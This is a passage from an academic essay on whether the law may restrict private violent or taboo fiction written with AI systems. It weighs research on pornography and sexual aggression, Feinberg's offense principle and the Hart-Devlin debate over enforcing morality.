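Frequent viewing gave a different result, which complicates what looks like strong support for a common cause. The adjusted probability of recent sexual violence rose from 11.5% among men who never watched violent pornography to 20.6% among those who watched it several times a day. For pornography in general, it fell slightly, from 13.8% to 12.4%, which could easily be chance. Hostile attitudes toward women and a detached attitude to sex seemed to mediate a little under half of the effect for violent pornography. This fits the rehearsal explanation, although the authors say their design cannot establish causes.

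The 20.6% figure is also less reliable than it seems. Only 1.1% of the sample, or about 21 men, watched violent pornography that often, so the estimate depends heavily on the trend among the other men. The men reported all of this at one time and from memory, and in one of the two panels only 2.2% of those invited completed the survey. "Violent" pornography included consensual sadomasochism. The analysis could also understate pornography's effect, because adjusting for a man's earlier assaults would hide some of that effect if pornography had contributed to them.

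In experiments, researchers can deal with the common-cause problem by randomly assigning people to watch pornography or something else. Dowling and Doherty describe an older meta-analysis in which pornography, especially violent pornography, increased aggressive responses in the laboratory. When Ferguson and Hartley pooled the experiments, the effects on aggressive behavior were small and not statistically significant. Researchers cannot wait to see whether a participant assaults someone, so they measure things like nonsexual aggression or stated intentions, usually soon after a single session. These conditions are very different from reading dark stories every night for five years.

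Realism may also matter. *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, a 2025 article on students, reports a stronger link among men who thought pornography was realistic and whose friends accepted myths about rape. A reader who knows that a story is invented might therefore be less affected than someone watching what appears to be a real couple. But this is only an inference from films to text, and fiction can still seem true to life.

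### What happened when pornography became legal

Crime statistics provide the best support for substitution. Communist Czechoslovakia banned all pornography. After the revolution in late 1989, pornography became widely available in what is now the Czech Republic, and even possessing child pornography remained legal there for nearly two decades. If such material strongly encouraged sexual crime, we might expect police to have recorded a large and lasting increase.

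Reported child sexual abuse dropped sharply, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Reported rape rose briefly, then returned to roughly its earlier level of 500 to 750 cases a year, even though the number of adult men had grown. Robbery and murders without a sexual motive increased over the same period, so a general fall in crime could not explain the figures.

Reported child abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, so the decline does not establish that pornography replaced some abuse. The revolution also changed the police, the economy, family life and people's willingness to talk about sex, all within a few years. Dowling and Doherty review similar studies from several countries, including Denmark, Japan and the United States, and conclude that such figures cannot by themselves show that pornography reduces sexual violence. The figures do make a very large rehearsal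 effect harder to believe, but a small one could easily go unnoticed among the other changes.

### Fantasy and behavior

Private fantasy is in some ways a better comparison than commercial pornography. In *Inferring Sexually Deviant Behavior From Corresponding Fantasies*, Williams, Cooper and colleagues (2009) gave 103 male students, and later another 88, anonymous questionnaires about their fantasies and behavior in nine categories, ranging from fetishes and bondage to sexual assault. In the first group, 95% reported at least one such fantasy. The average correlation between a fantasy and the matching behavior was 0.44 in the first group and 0.47 in the second.

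These correlations are much higher than those in the research on games. Even so, only 38% of the men in the first group who had fantasized about acting in one of these ways had done so, while 96% of those who had acted had also fantasized about it. An investigator who meets mostly offenders will therefore find that almost all of them have had such fantasies, and may wrongly conclude that the fantasies identify offenders.

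This mistake can help convict the wrong person. Williams and colleagues describe the American case of *Colorado v. Masters*, in which prosecutors relied heavily on a man's violent sexual drawings to convict him of murder, though he had no history of violence. A judge threw out the conviction in 2008 after DNA tests pointed to someone else.

In the second group, fantasies were linked to behavior only among men who scored high on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits such as callousness and impulsiveness. The same was true of pornography and deviant behavior. If this is right, a rule for everyone would mostly restrict people for whom there is no link. However, the sample was small and "high" meant only the upper half of it, so these students were not necessarily clinical psychopaths.

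The study provides less evidence about the invented-child story. In the first group, 13% of the men reported sexual fantasies about children, and 5%, or about five men, reported related behavior. The correlation between the two was 0.13 and not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a strong link.

The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. As the paper notes, a fantasy might encourage an act, a man might be reliving something he has already done, or a strong sex drive might produce both. The paper also counts cross-dressing and bondage as "deviant" behavior, though they harm nobody if everyone involved consents. A student who imagines tying up his willing girlfriend and then does so strengthens the correlation without harming anyone.

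The United States Sentencing Commission, which sets guidelines for federal judges, has studied people convicted of possessing, receiving or distributing child abuse images. In its 2012 report, about a third of them also had a known history of sexually abusive or similar conduct. In its 2021 report, the share was 48%. Both figures cover only people caught with pictures of real children, and investigators may find the worst offenders more easily. The 2021 report also found that police rearrested only 4.3% for a new sex offense within three years of release or the start of probation. Arrests miss many crimes, so the true rate was probably higher. Neither report shows whether the images led anyone to abuse a child, and the findings apply even less to a written story with no real victim.

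### How much of this applies to written fiction?

Very little of the evidence addresses this question directly. The studies examined games, pictures, films and fantasies, and usually asked people to report their own conduct. None measured what happens when an adult reads a violent story alone or develops one with an AI system over several months.

AI role-play might be worse than any of these because the user directs the scene, the model adapts to what excites him, and the story never has to end. The same features might also make it a better substitute, since a man who can get exactly the scene he wants may have less reason to look for anything else. Reading also takes effort and imagination, which could make a scene more influential or could remind the reader that he is inventing it. Without studies of AI role-play itself, these are all guesses.

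Even for pornography, the most useful research is scarce. Bhuptani, Cashin and Orchowski (2025), in *The Impact of Violent Pornography on Sexual Coercive Behaviors Among College Men*, note that few studies have followed men over time to see how violent pornography relates to later coercion. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States 2026* (2026) likewise calls for long-term studies of representative samples. A company could accidentally make a useful experiment possible if it stopped writing violent sexual stories in one country a year before another. Researchers could then compare changes in reported assaults, provided that enough people used the service and did not just switch to another.

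### An example with a million readers

Invented numbers can at least show what we would need to know. Suppose that a million adults read violent private stories. Without the stories, 1,000 of them would attack someone in a given year. The risk is not the same for everyone:

- 40,000 high-risk readers each have a 1 in 100 chance of attacking someone, which makes 400 attackers.
- The other 960,000 each have a 1 in 1,600 chance, which makes 600 attackers.

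Now suppose that the stories increase the risk by 10% for the high-risk readers and reduce it by 5% for everyone else. They then produce 40 extra attackers and prevent 30, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,010. Slightly different effects would change the result:

| Rise for high-risk readers | Fall for the others | Extra attackers | Attackers prevented | Net effect of the stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
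| 20% | 5% | 80 | 30 | 50 more |
| 10% | none | 40 | 0 | 40 more |
| 10% | 5% | 40 | 30 | 10 more |
| 5% | 5% | 20 | 30 | 10 fewer |
| 10% | 10% | 40 | 60 | 20 fewer |

With these base rates, the stories do net harm if the percentage fall in risk for ordinary readers is less than two-thirds of the percentage rise for high-risk readers. If the rise is 10%, the stories reduce harm overall when the fall is more than about 6.7%. Dowling and Doherty estimated that the adjusted risk of sexual violence rose by about 11% with each step up their seven-point scale for watching violent pornography. A 10% rise is therefore not absurd, but nobody has a comparable estimate for stories, and the size of any fall is even less certain.

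These effects would be very hard to detect. A randomized trial would need about 157 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 attackers per million at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting even the 10% rise among high-risk readers would require about 163,000 people in each group, and the example has only 40,000 such readers altogether. So a study of a few hundred or a few thousand people could easily find no effect even if the stories were causing or preventing dozens of attacks.

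Banning stories that are harmful on balance could still increase the number of attackers if high-risk readers evaded the ban more often than ordinary readers. Suppose that 90% of ordinary readers obeyed but only 30% of high-risk readers did, while the rest ran a model at home. In the case where the stories produce 10 more attackers overall, the ban would prevent 12 of the 40 additional attackers, but 27 of the 30 people whom the stories had kept from attacking would now attack. The ban would therefore result in 15 more attackers.

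Restricting only the high-risk readers would avoid this problem. Dowling and Doherty suggest something similar for pornography, including filters on personal devices, conditions of probation or parole, and therapy for men at higher risk. In the example, a perfectly enforced restriction would prevent all 40 extra attacks and keep the benefit for everyone else. It would also restrict 39,560 people who would not have attacked anyone that year even with access to the stories. The authorities would also need a fair way to identify the high-risk readers, such as a previous conviction for violence.

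## Can fiction that nobody else sees offend anyone?

Under the offense principle, the law may restrict a story that seriously offends people other than the user, even if it never makes anyone more dangerous. The critic therefore doesn't need to rely on correlations between fiction and dangerous behavior. But a story offends people only if they feel offended. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, quotes the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, who says we cannot take offense "without having the appropriate mental experience". The neighbor who doesn't know about the story written about him may still be harmed by it, but it hasn't offended him yet.

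### Offense as a nuisance

Feinberg developed the offense principle in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. Like his harm principle, it requires a prohibition to be effective and no more burdensome than necessary, but the aim is to prevent serious offense rather than harm. "Offense" covers disgust, shock, shame, embarrassment, irritation and even boredom. Feinberg did not count these states as harms because they normally pass and leave us "as whole and undamaged as we were before".

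Feinberg argued that the criminal law should care about offense, even though the feelings pass, because offensive conduct resembles a nuisance such as a foul smell or a piercing noise. The noise damages nothing, but you can't work or rest while it goes on, so it limits your freedom. Simpson calls liberals who accept this argument "Balancers", because they weigh one person's liberty against another's. "Hard-nosed Liberals" think such friction is part of living among people who differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's official position rules out offense as a ground for coercion, while Hart accepted it in some cases.

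### The ride on the bus

Feinberg asks the reader to imagine riding a crowded bus to an important appointment. The lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) reproduce his 31 short stories about the other passengers. A man who has not washed for a month sits down beside the reader. Another scratches his fingernails across a slate and refuses to stop. A group eats a revolting picnic, mourners break open a coffin and beat the corpse, and a couple has sex in the seat in front. One passenger wears a swastika armband. Another juggles a realistic toy grenade and leers. In the milder stories, a man wears a shirt in violently clashing colors, or two people hold a boring conversation that the reader cannot help hearing.

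Most readers will probably think the law may forbid some of this conduct, even though nobody on the bus is harmed in Feinberg's sense. But hardly anyone would prosecute the man in the shirt, so a usable offense principle needs a way to tell these cases apart.

Several of the stories involve only words or pictures, such as an obscene T-shirt or a banner with a racist caricature, so Feinberg did not exempt expression. But in all 31 stories the passenger sees, hears or smells the offending thing and cannot easily get away from it. If the couple went home, the other passengers would have little to complain about, but some would still object if the mourners took the corpse home, a difference that becomes important later.

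### The balancing test

Feinberg borrowed his method from the law of private nuisance, in which a court weighs the neighbors' discomfort against the usefulness of whatever causes it. The seriousness of the offense depends on how intense the feeling is, how long it lasts and how widely people would share it. Offense counts for less if people could easily have avoided it, and for very little if they agreed to the experience, for example by buying a ticket to a horror film. It also counts for little if only an unusually sensitive person would feel it.

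The reasonableness of the conduct is weighed on the other side. Brubaker's 1986 review, which shares the book's title, *Offense to Others*, lists five factors: the conduct's personal importance to the actor, its social value, the nature of the locality, the availability of less offensive alternatives, and whether the actor acts out of spite. Free expression always has some social value on this test, even when what is expressed is worthless.

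Feinberg's test does not require people to have a good reason to take offense. He thought a ban could be reasonable if nearly everyone finds something intensely offensive and doing it has hardly any value. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he tried to keep small groups from dictating to everyone else by requiring a reaction that we could expect from almost anyone chosen at random from the whole nation, regardless of "sect, faction, race, age, or sex".

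### One story in four settings

The incest story is a good test because the argument from harm against it was so weak that offense would have to provide most of the justification for restricting it. Suppose the same text is displayed on a billboard, read aloud by a man on a bus, shelved in a marked section of a bookshop, and written in a private chat.

| Factor | Billboard | Read aloud on a bus | Marked section of a bookshop | Private chat |
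|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | High for many people | High, and hard to ignore | Mild, for a stray browser | None |
| Duration | A few seconds each | The whole journey | Until the browser closes the book | None |
| Extent | Thousands of people | Everyone in earshot | Very few people | Nobody |
| Avoidability | Poor | Poor | Easy | Nobody has anything to avoid |
| Consent | No | No | Yes, for those who choose the shelf | Yes, from the only reader |
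| Abnormal sensitivity | Most people would object, so little to discount | The same | May explain some complaints | No complaint to discount |
| Value of the conduct | Small: the billboard adds little to having the story | Small, for the same reason | Real, for writer and reader | Real, for the reader |
| Alternative times and places | Many | Silent reading | Few | None that would offend less |
| Spite | Possible | Likely if he ignores requests to stop | Unlikely | Nobody to spite |

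The billboard is close to one of Feinberg's own examples, a sexual advertisement in Times Square that faces people as they leave the subway. He saw no way to justify banning it on grounds of harm, which is partly why he accepted the offense principle. If 100,000 people each see the billboard for five seconds, they spend a total of about 139 hours looking at it. Forty bus passengers who listen to the story for half an hour spend only 20 hours in total, but each endures it for 360 times as long as a passerby sees the billboard. Feinberg's test depends on more than the total hours, so a ban on either could be reasonable.

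An obscene book on a bookshop shelf offends almost nobody. Feinberg asked of such a book, "who is there to be offended?" The people who choose to read it will not mind it, and anyone who opens it by mistake can close it again. Feinberg added that a closed book gives off nothing like the smell of garbage.

In the private chat, the intensity, duration and extent of the offense are all zero, so there is no offense for avoidability, consent or abnormal sensitivity to reduce. The alternatives factor counts against the man reading aloud on the bus, because he could read silently or wait until he got home, but the user is already reading silently at home.

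In a private chat, the user is the one person who could still take offense. The offense principle protects people other than the one whose conduct the law restricts, and when the law restricts the provider, the user is one of those other people. If he asks for a family drama and the model writes an incest scene he didn't ask for, he has a fair complaint against the provider. The complaint is minor because he can stop reading, and a content setting would deal with it. It does not support a rule against writing the scene for people who ask for it.

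### Distress at the mere thought

Suppose a newspaper reports that thousands of people use a chatbot to write the invented-child story. Many readers would feel sick, even though they never see such a story. This is *bare-knowledge offense*, distress at merely knowing that something goes on. It offers the strongest case for using the offense principle against private fiction.

Feinberg discussed offense at things people don't witness under the heading of *profound offense*, which he distinguished from nuisance. A nuisance affects people only if they perceive it, and its unpleasantness is why they consider it wrong. Profound offense can come from the mere idea of something, which people find unpleasant because they consider it wrong. Someone who feels it need not think of himself as the victim. The examples in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides include an aged survivor of a Nazi death camp who sees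 American Nazis parade through her town, and a principled vegetarian who may be hurt as much by a meat eater's presence as by a blow to the face.

Profound offense may reverse the result of the four settings. People can't avoid a thought by looking away, so the factor that made the bookshop harmless now favors restriction. The extent of the offense is also no longer zero, because millions of people may have read the newspaper. Simester and von Hirsch point out that Feinberg admitted that, on his test, the law could in principle prohibit something done behind closed doors if "the very thought" of it upset enough people.

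Hart thought that protecting people from distress at what others do in private would leave only, in the words Brubaker quotes, "liberty to do those things to which no one seriously objects", which Hart called "clearly nugatory", or worthless. People could be forbidden to eat meat because it pains a vegetarian neighbor, or an atheist forbidden to keep a diary because it pains the devout man next door.

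A defender of the ban can answer that Hart goes too far. The law might count bare-knowledge offense only when nearly everyone feels it, which would leave meat eaters alone. This would protect some liberty, but only the part that needs it least, since people with popular tastes rarely have to worry about the criminal law. Feinberg's demand for a nearly universal reaction was meant to protect eccentric people from small groups of objectors. Here it would leave them unprotected whenever most people objected.

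Feinberg's own reply begins by asking what the objector is complaining about. The passenger on the bus would gladly accept earplugs, since the noise was his whole complaint. But if a pill could permanently remove all distress at the invented-child story while leaving the stories as they are, I doubt that many objectors would accept it. They would say that it removes the wrong thing, because their distress is a response to what they see as an evil, and they want the evil to stop.

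Feinberg presented the result as a dilemma. An objector who relies on her own discomfort has a genuine offense claim, but a bad feeling about a stranger's reading is hardly enough to justify a criminal conviction. If she relies instead on the wickedness of the story, her claim may be much stronger, but it now rests on legal moralism rather than the offense principle. Her distress then adds very little to her case, because by her own account the story should be banned even if nobody had ever heard of it.

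Brubaker objects that this dilemma works only on people who are already liberals. Feinberg's liberal may not act on legal moralism "by definition", but someone who feels profound offense at incest may think they have better reason to reject liberalism than to reject the feeling. He is right that the dilemma does not refute legal moralism, but it does show that nobody can reach the moralist's conclusion by pointing to how upset people are. Moralists still have to argue that immorality alone can justify a ban.

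Brubaker's other objection is more awkward for Feinberg, who had argued in an earlier essay that punishment expresses society's condemnation of a crime. Brubaker thinks this condemnation does nothing to prevent harm or direct offense beyond what the penalty already does. So, on this view, its purpose must be to relieve the distress that the public feels at knowing about the crime, which Feinberg refused to count. One answer is that by condemning burglary, society also tells the victim that the burglar wronged him. And even if condemnation relieves public distress, that relief might be a welcome effect of punishing burglars without being a reason to make burglary a crime.

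Mill might even have welcomed the distress. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that Mill valued moral confrontation because it shatters complacency, and so must have seen distress at other people's ways of life as a positive good. This defense applies only weakly to private fiction, because a story in a private chat doesn't challenge anyone's opinions the way a couple openly living in an unpopular way challenges their neighbors'. Any argument about the story starts only with the newspaper report.

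Simpson argues that regulating offense can increase it in practice, because regulation encourages people to take offense more readily. The effect might be even more direct for private fiction, since every prosecution would tell the public about a story it would otherwise never have heard of, and that knowledge is what causes the bare-knowledge offense the law is meant to prevent.

### Must offense rest on a wrong?

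Simester and von Hirsch think Feinberg got into this difficulty by defining offense as an unpleasant feeling. If a stranger is wearing a luminous orange tie, telling him that such ties annoy you gives him no reason to take it off. You need a further reason, for instance that he is wearing it to insult your club. They argue that legal punishment requires such a reason even more, since it censures people, and censure makes sense only if the person has done something wrong.

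Simester and von Hirsch also show why upsetting many people is not enough to make conduct offensive. Suppose Alabama still had a convention against people of different races touching in public. An interracial couple who held hands in a park might upset nearly everyone there, but their conduct would not be offensive in the relevant sense, because nobody has a good reason to object to it. Feinberg's test could protect the couple by giving great weight to the value of their conduct. Simester and von Hirsch would not need to balance that value against the onlookers' upset, because they would give the upset no weight.

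They give two examples of wrongs that would qualify. One is insult, in which someone treats another person with contempt. The other is exhibitionism, which they describe as a kind of privacy violation in reverse, because the couple on the bus force other people into their intimate life. Conventions help decide what counts as an insult or an intimate act, but neither wrong is simply a breach of convention. Both also involve another person. On this account, an audience is part of what makes conduct offensive, and exhibitionism "cannot occur unwitnessed". The offense principle then doesn't cover the private chat, no matter how many newspaper readers feel sick.

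This version is easier to defend than Feinberg's, but it requires lawmakers to decide which reasons for taking offense are good ones, which Feinberg had hoped to avoid. It differs from legal moralism because the wrong must be a failure to respect a particular person, so a general belief that a story is wicked does not qualify.

### Can a private story insult survivors?

A survivor of child abuse could claim that kind of wrong. She might say that the invented-child story insults her and other survivors because it turns what happened to them into entertainment. Her complaint would be about the insult, rather than about the existence of an evil or her distress at the thought of it. The political theorist Emily McTernan argues in *On Taking Offence* that offense is often a valuable response to an affront to one's social standing. If she is right, the survivor's reaction could be a way of insisting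 that what happened to her matters, and we should not dismiss it as oversensitivity.

Feinberg's example of the Nazi parade shows both the strength and the limits of the survivor's claim. The marchers wear their uniforms down the main street so that people like her will see them and understand what they mean. Simester and von Hirsch likewise say that the conduct must *be* insulting, for example because it is "intended and understood to be grossly derogatory", and that a person's feeling insulted is not enough. The user of a private chat addresses no one. He may feel contempt for survivors, may never have thought about them, or may be a survivor himself trying to make sense of what happened to him.

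People can insult someone behind her back. Two colleagues who mock a third at lunch wrong her even if she never finds out, partly by lowering each other's opinion of her. A man who mutters the same joke alone in his car seems to show a bad attitude without insulting her. Whether the attitude itself is wrong is a separate question, and a ban aimed at it would need a justification other than insult.

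The survivor has a stronger complaint against a provider that promotes such stories. If a company put an abuse scenario on its front page, it would be publicly treating her suffering as a selling point. Feinberg made a similar exception for offensive conduct that is obtrusively advertised, and imagined a neon sign offering tickets to cannibalism and incest. Lawmakers could ban the sign without inquiring into what customers read at home.

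### People who come across the text

Sometimes another person does read the story, and any distress is then a response to the text itself rather than to the mere thought of it. Who has a complaint, and against whom, depends largely on how the text reached the reader.

A *reviewer at the provider* may have to read the incest story because software flagged it. Her disgust is real, and she cannot avoid it without giving up her job. But the company, not the user, put the text in front of her, and did so for its own purposes. In Simester and von Hirsch's terms, she has been drawn into someone else's intimate life, though not by him. If years of reading such material give her a lasting illness, that is harm, and she has a claim against her employer. The company could limit her hours on the worst material or show her a summary first. The case changes if a user knows that someone will review his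 chats and writes something vile to upset that person. He has an audience and a spiteful motive, much like the man with the slate on the bus.

A wife might open her husband's laptop and find the murder story. If she went looking, she invaded his privacy and could easily have avoided the shock. If he left the story open on the kitchen table, he was careless, and she has a mild, ordinary complaint. Often, though, she would be troubled by what she thinks she has learned about him rather than by the text itself, since she may own a shelf of novels about killers. That may be a reason to talk to him or even to leave him, but the law does not usually protect people from discovering things about their spouses.

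The neighbor who finds out has the strongest complaint, and Feinberg's dilemma does not answer it. Feinberg allowed that profound offense can also be personal. His example is a widow who learns that scientists have smashed her late husband's face in an experiment. She objects because he was her husband, not on behalf of morality in general. The neighbor can make the same kind of personal complaint, since his own name and body are involved.

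When a man discovers a user's private story about him, some of his distress may be fear. If he reasonably believes that the user will attack him, and he stops sleeping or moves house, the discovery has set back his interests and his complaint is partly about harm. If the user sent him the story, it might be an insult or a threat, and it would no longer be private fiction.

It is less clear that the story invades the neighbor's privacy. In another of Feinberg's examples, women who worked as miners found that someone had bored peepholes through the wall of their shower room. The men who used the holes wronged the women even before anyone found out, because they saw what the women had a right to hide. The user invented his scene, so it contains no secret about the neighbor's body or life. If he had based it on medical details he learned in confidence, it would be closer to the miners' case,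 but the breach of confidence would be wrong even without the story.

The neighbor's complaint is therefore mainly one of personal offense, and it is serious. On the balancing test, the offense is very intense and he did nothing to invite it, though it affects only him and perhaps his family. The alternatives factor also counts against the user, who could have invented a name. Of the four stories, this is the only one with something substantial to weigh against the user while he keeps the text to himself, and even here it is only a risk of offense if the text gets out. A law against spreading such a story would address that risk directly. Under a law against writing it, the neighbor would very likely learn of the story from the prosecution and so suffer the distress that the law was supposed to prevent.

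## May the law punish immorality in private?

Restricting something as harmful or offensive requires a person who is harmed or offended. Patrick Devlin defended a ground for punishment that seems to require neither, so it can apply to a story with only one reader. He developed it in reply to a government committee that had tried to define a part of private life where the criminal law should not apply.

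### The Wolfenden report

In 1954 the British government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. Sex between men was then a crime in England even if both were willing adults and nobody else knew. The committee reported in September 1957. It recommended, by twelve votes to one, that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be criminal.

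The report also said the purpose of the criminal law was to preserve order and decency, protect citizens from what is "offensive or injurious", and guard people against exploitation and corruption, especially if they are young, weak or dependent. Beyond that, "there must remain a realm of private morality and immorality" that is not the law's business. The committee added that this did not condone private immorality. Likewise, it did not want to make prostitution illegal, but it did want to clear prostitutes from the streets because soliciting was a nuisance to passersby. Parliament acted against street soliciting in 1959 but did not legalize private homosexual acts until 1967, and then only in England and Wales.

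The four stories are easy cases under the committee's test. The user is an adult, nobody else sees the stories, and nobody can exploit or corrupt an invented character. The neighbor is real, but the story about him doesn't affect him while it stays private.

### Devlin's argument from shared morality

Devlin answered the committee in his British Academy lecture on March 18, 1959, although Feinberg and some others date it to 1958. He objected to the committee's principle but had no great wish to imprison gay men. In his evidence to the Wolfenden Committee, quoted in the New York Review of Books, he said he could not remember ever passing a prison sentence in a case that involved no danger of corruption. He suggested keeping the most serious offense and relaxing the law on lesser ones.

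In *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), Devlin asked whether society may judge moral questions or must leave them to each individual. He answered that a society is a community of ideas, including ideas about how its members should live. Most English people accepted monogamy because they were Christians, but non-Christians had to accept it too, because it was "built into the house in which we live". He thought a society would fall apart if its members lost their basic agreement about good and evil. Hart later named this the *disintegration thesis*.

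Devlin then asked whether society may use the law to enforce its moral judgments. If a shared morality is as necessary as a government, he argued, society may protect both in the same way. The law against treason does not exempt plots made in private homes, and he thought it equally impossible to exempt an area of private immorality in advance. He held that there could be "no theoretical limits" to legislation against treason or immorality.

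Devlin gave the example of a man who gets drunk at home every night. The man may hurt only himself, but Devlin asked what would happen if a quarter or half of the population did the same. He argued that nobody can say in advance how many drunkards a society must tolerate before it may legislate. Similarly, someone worried about private fiction could argue that one user with an incest story does not matter but ten million might.

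Lawmakers also need to know what the shared morality is. Devlin thought a majority was too little to require and unanimity too much. He relied instead on the "reasonable man" of English law, and pictured him in the jury box. By Devlin's test, an act is immoral for legal purposes if we could expect any twelve people chosen at random to agree, after discussion, that it is immoral. They need not have worked out why, since the reasonable man's judgment "may be largely a matter of feeling".

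Twelve random people would surely condemn murder, incest and child abuse, but they would have to judge the user for writing or reading a story. Several of them probably own crime novels, so they probably wouldn't all condemn a murder story. They might well disagree about the incest story. They are most likely to agree in condemning the story about the abuse of an invented child.

English judges soon gave juries a similar role. In *Shaw v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had published a directory of prostitutes. One of his crimes was conspiracy to corrupt public morals, which in practice could mean agreeing to do something that a jury thought might lead another person morally astray. Hart objected that people could no longer know beforehand what was criminal. A user who relied on Devlin's standard would have the same problem, because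 he would have to guess what a jury might think of his story.

### Devlin's own limits

Devlin thought lawmakers should be restrained by "elastic" principles rather than fixed rules. He held that they should tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows, so a majority's dislike of a practice is not enough without "a real feeling of reprobation". He thought no society could do without "intolerance, indignation, and disgust", and that deep and genuine disgust is a good sign that toleration is near its limit. But he also wanted people to ask calmly whether they regarded a vice as so abominable that its mere presence was an offense.

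The limits of tolerance change from one generation to the next, and a law is hard to repeal once the anger behind it has faded. Devlin therefore advised lawmakers to be slow to act on new moral questions. Fiction written by AI raises such a question. He also thought that the criminal law should set only a minimum standard of conduct and respect privacy as far as possible.

These principles protect the user more than the phrase "no theoretical limits" suggests. Devlin said that toleration in matters of conscience extends beyond thought and speech to action, which implies that thought and speech are easier to tolerate. But he might not have counted a taste for violent stories as a matter of conscience.

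Devlin gave two reasons for the law to show restraint in punishing private acts. The police detect such acts haphazardly when nobody complains, and people generally dislike telephone tapping and interference with the mail. Hosted AI services weaken the first reason but not the second.

### What existing law shows

Devlin also argued, without relying on predictions about society, that English criminal law already enforced morality as such. A killer could not plead that his victim had asked to die, and a brother and sister who willingly had sex in private committed a crime. He reasoned that if the law existed only to protect individuals, they could choose to give up its protection. He concluded that there was "only one explanation", namely that the law upholds certain moral principles for the sake of society as a whole.

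Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), much of which Burra's course packet *HUL 360* (2018) reprints. He argued that when the law refuses to accept a victim's consent, it may be acting paternalistically, to protect people from harm they agree to, rather than enforcing morality. A law against cruelty to animals may likewise aim to spare the animals pain rather than to punish wickedness. Neither explanation fits a ban on the incest story, because no victim has consented to anything and no animal suffers. Unless the ban aims to protect the user from himself, it would be a purer case of enforcing morality than most of Devlin's examples.

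James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge who attacked Mill in 1873, made a subtler argument that Devlin later took up. Judges punish a more wicked offender more severely even if the damage is the same, so Stephen argued that wickedness could also help decide what is a crime. Hart replied that what should be a crime and how severely to punish it are separate questions. Devlin thought they were both part of the question of what justifies the punishment.

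Feinberg defends Hart by comparing criminal law to football. Football exists for exercise and entertainment, not to punish vice, yet officials rightly treat a deliberate foul as worse than an accidental one, because treating them alike would be unfair. Similarly, a criminal law whose only purpose is to prevent harm and offense can still measure blame fairly. The reply seems sound. Even if it failed, Stephen's argument is about people who have already done something criminal on other grounds, and the reader of the murder story has not.

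### A changed society and a destroyed one

Hart distinguished *positive morality*, the morality that a society actually holds, from *critical morality*, the general principles by which people can judge it. The positive morality of some societies has condemned association between people of different races, but that does not show that they were right to punish it. Devlin's principle that a society may take the steps it needs to survive is itself a claim of critical morality. Hart doubted it, because the disintegration of a society mainly devoted to persecuting a minority might be better than its survival.

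He also separated two theses about enforcing morality. According to the *moderate thesis*, a shared morality holds society together, and punishing immorality is a way to preserve it. According to the *extreme thesis*, enforcing morality is valuable even if immoral acts do not weaken society. Hart thought that Devlin mostly defended the moderate thesis and Stephen the extreme one. Under the moderate thesis, someone who wants to ban the incest story has to show that it affects society. Under the extreme thesis, it may be enough that the story is wrong, which raises the question of whether it can be wrong to imagine evil for pleasure.

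Hart's main objection to the moderate thesis was that it lacked evidence. Devlin claimed that societies in the past had often begun to fall apart when their moral ties weakened, but he did not name a society that had collapsed because its members privately broke its sexual rules. Hart thought the claim no more credible than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He agreed that no society could survive without rules against killing, theft and dishonesty. But Devlin seemed to assume that morality is "a single seamless web", so people who break the sexual rules are likely to break the others too. Hart knew of no evidence for that.

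Hart suspected that a confusion had hidden the gap. Every society plausibly needs *some* shared morality, but it does not follow that a society is identical with the morality it holds at the moment, so that any change in the morality destroys the society. On that view, we could never say that England's morality had changed, only that one England had disappeared and another had replaced it. Hart compared a change in sexual morality to a peaceful change in a country's constitution, not to the violent overthrow of its government.

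### Devlin's answer

Devlin replied in a footnote when he republished the lecture in 1965. As Bassham reports in *Legislating Morality* (2012), Devlin denied that every departure from shared morality, or every subversive act, threatens society. He claimed only that both are "capable in their nature of threatening the existence of society", and that the law therefore cannot rule out acting against either.

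Hart complained that Devlin used strong public disapproval twice, first to show that an act might endanger society and then to show that it really did. Bassham thinks this is unfair, because Devlin considered disapproval only at the second stage, when deciding whether to punish, and even then did not think it was enough. But Bassham agrees with Hart that Devlin needed, at some point in his argument, substantial evidence that private immorality is a serious danger, and that he never supplied it.

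The two men also understood "not the law's business" differently. In Bassham's example, the length of people's hair is normally no business of the law, but a major outbreak of lice could change that. Devlin meant that the law can't promise to ignore any kind of conduct in all circumstances. In that sense, both private fiction and haircuts are the law's business. A defender of the incest story can therefore accept Devlin's footnote without conceding much, because it allows lawmakers to consider the story but they still need a reason to ban it.

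### What would count as evidence?

Hart returned to the problem in *Social Solidarity and the Enforcement of Morality* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1967), where he looked to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim for a more developed version of the disintegration thesis. As Thomas explains in *Social solidarity and the enforcement of morality revisited*, Durkheim thought that shared beliefs bind people together, and that punishing crime keeps those beliefs strong by giving the public's anger an outlet. On this view, punishment is mainly meant to affect honest people rather than the criminal.

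Hart suggested that historians could look for evidence in societies that had disintegrated, asking whether a decline in shared morality came first and helped to cause the collapse. But even a clear answer about ancient Rome might be weak evidence about a modern industrial country.

The other place to look for evidence was psychology. If people stop sharing a moral rule, they may simply become more permissive about the conduct it covered. Supporting the disintegration thesis would then require evidence that permissiveness spreads, for example that people who give up sexual restraint also become less able to control their violence or dishonesty. Or groups with different moralities may live side by side, and we would need to know whether they come into conflict or tolerate each other, as many rival churches now do.

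In his later essays, Devlin accepted that moralities change, but thought a society could not simply swap one for another. It would have to pass through a dangerous period with no common morality. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* answers that people rarely question the whole of their morality at once. They can go on agreeing about murder and theft while they argue about sex. Devlin's fear makes sense only if morality is what Hart called a seamless web, with its parts so closely connected that damage to one endangers all the rest.

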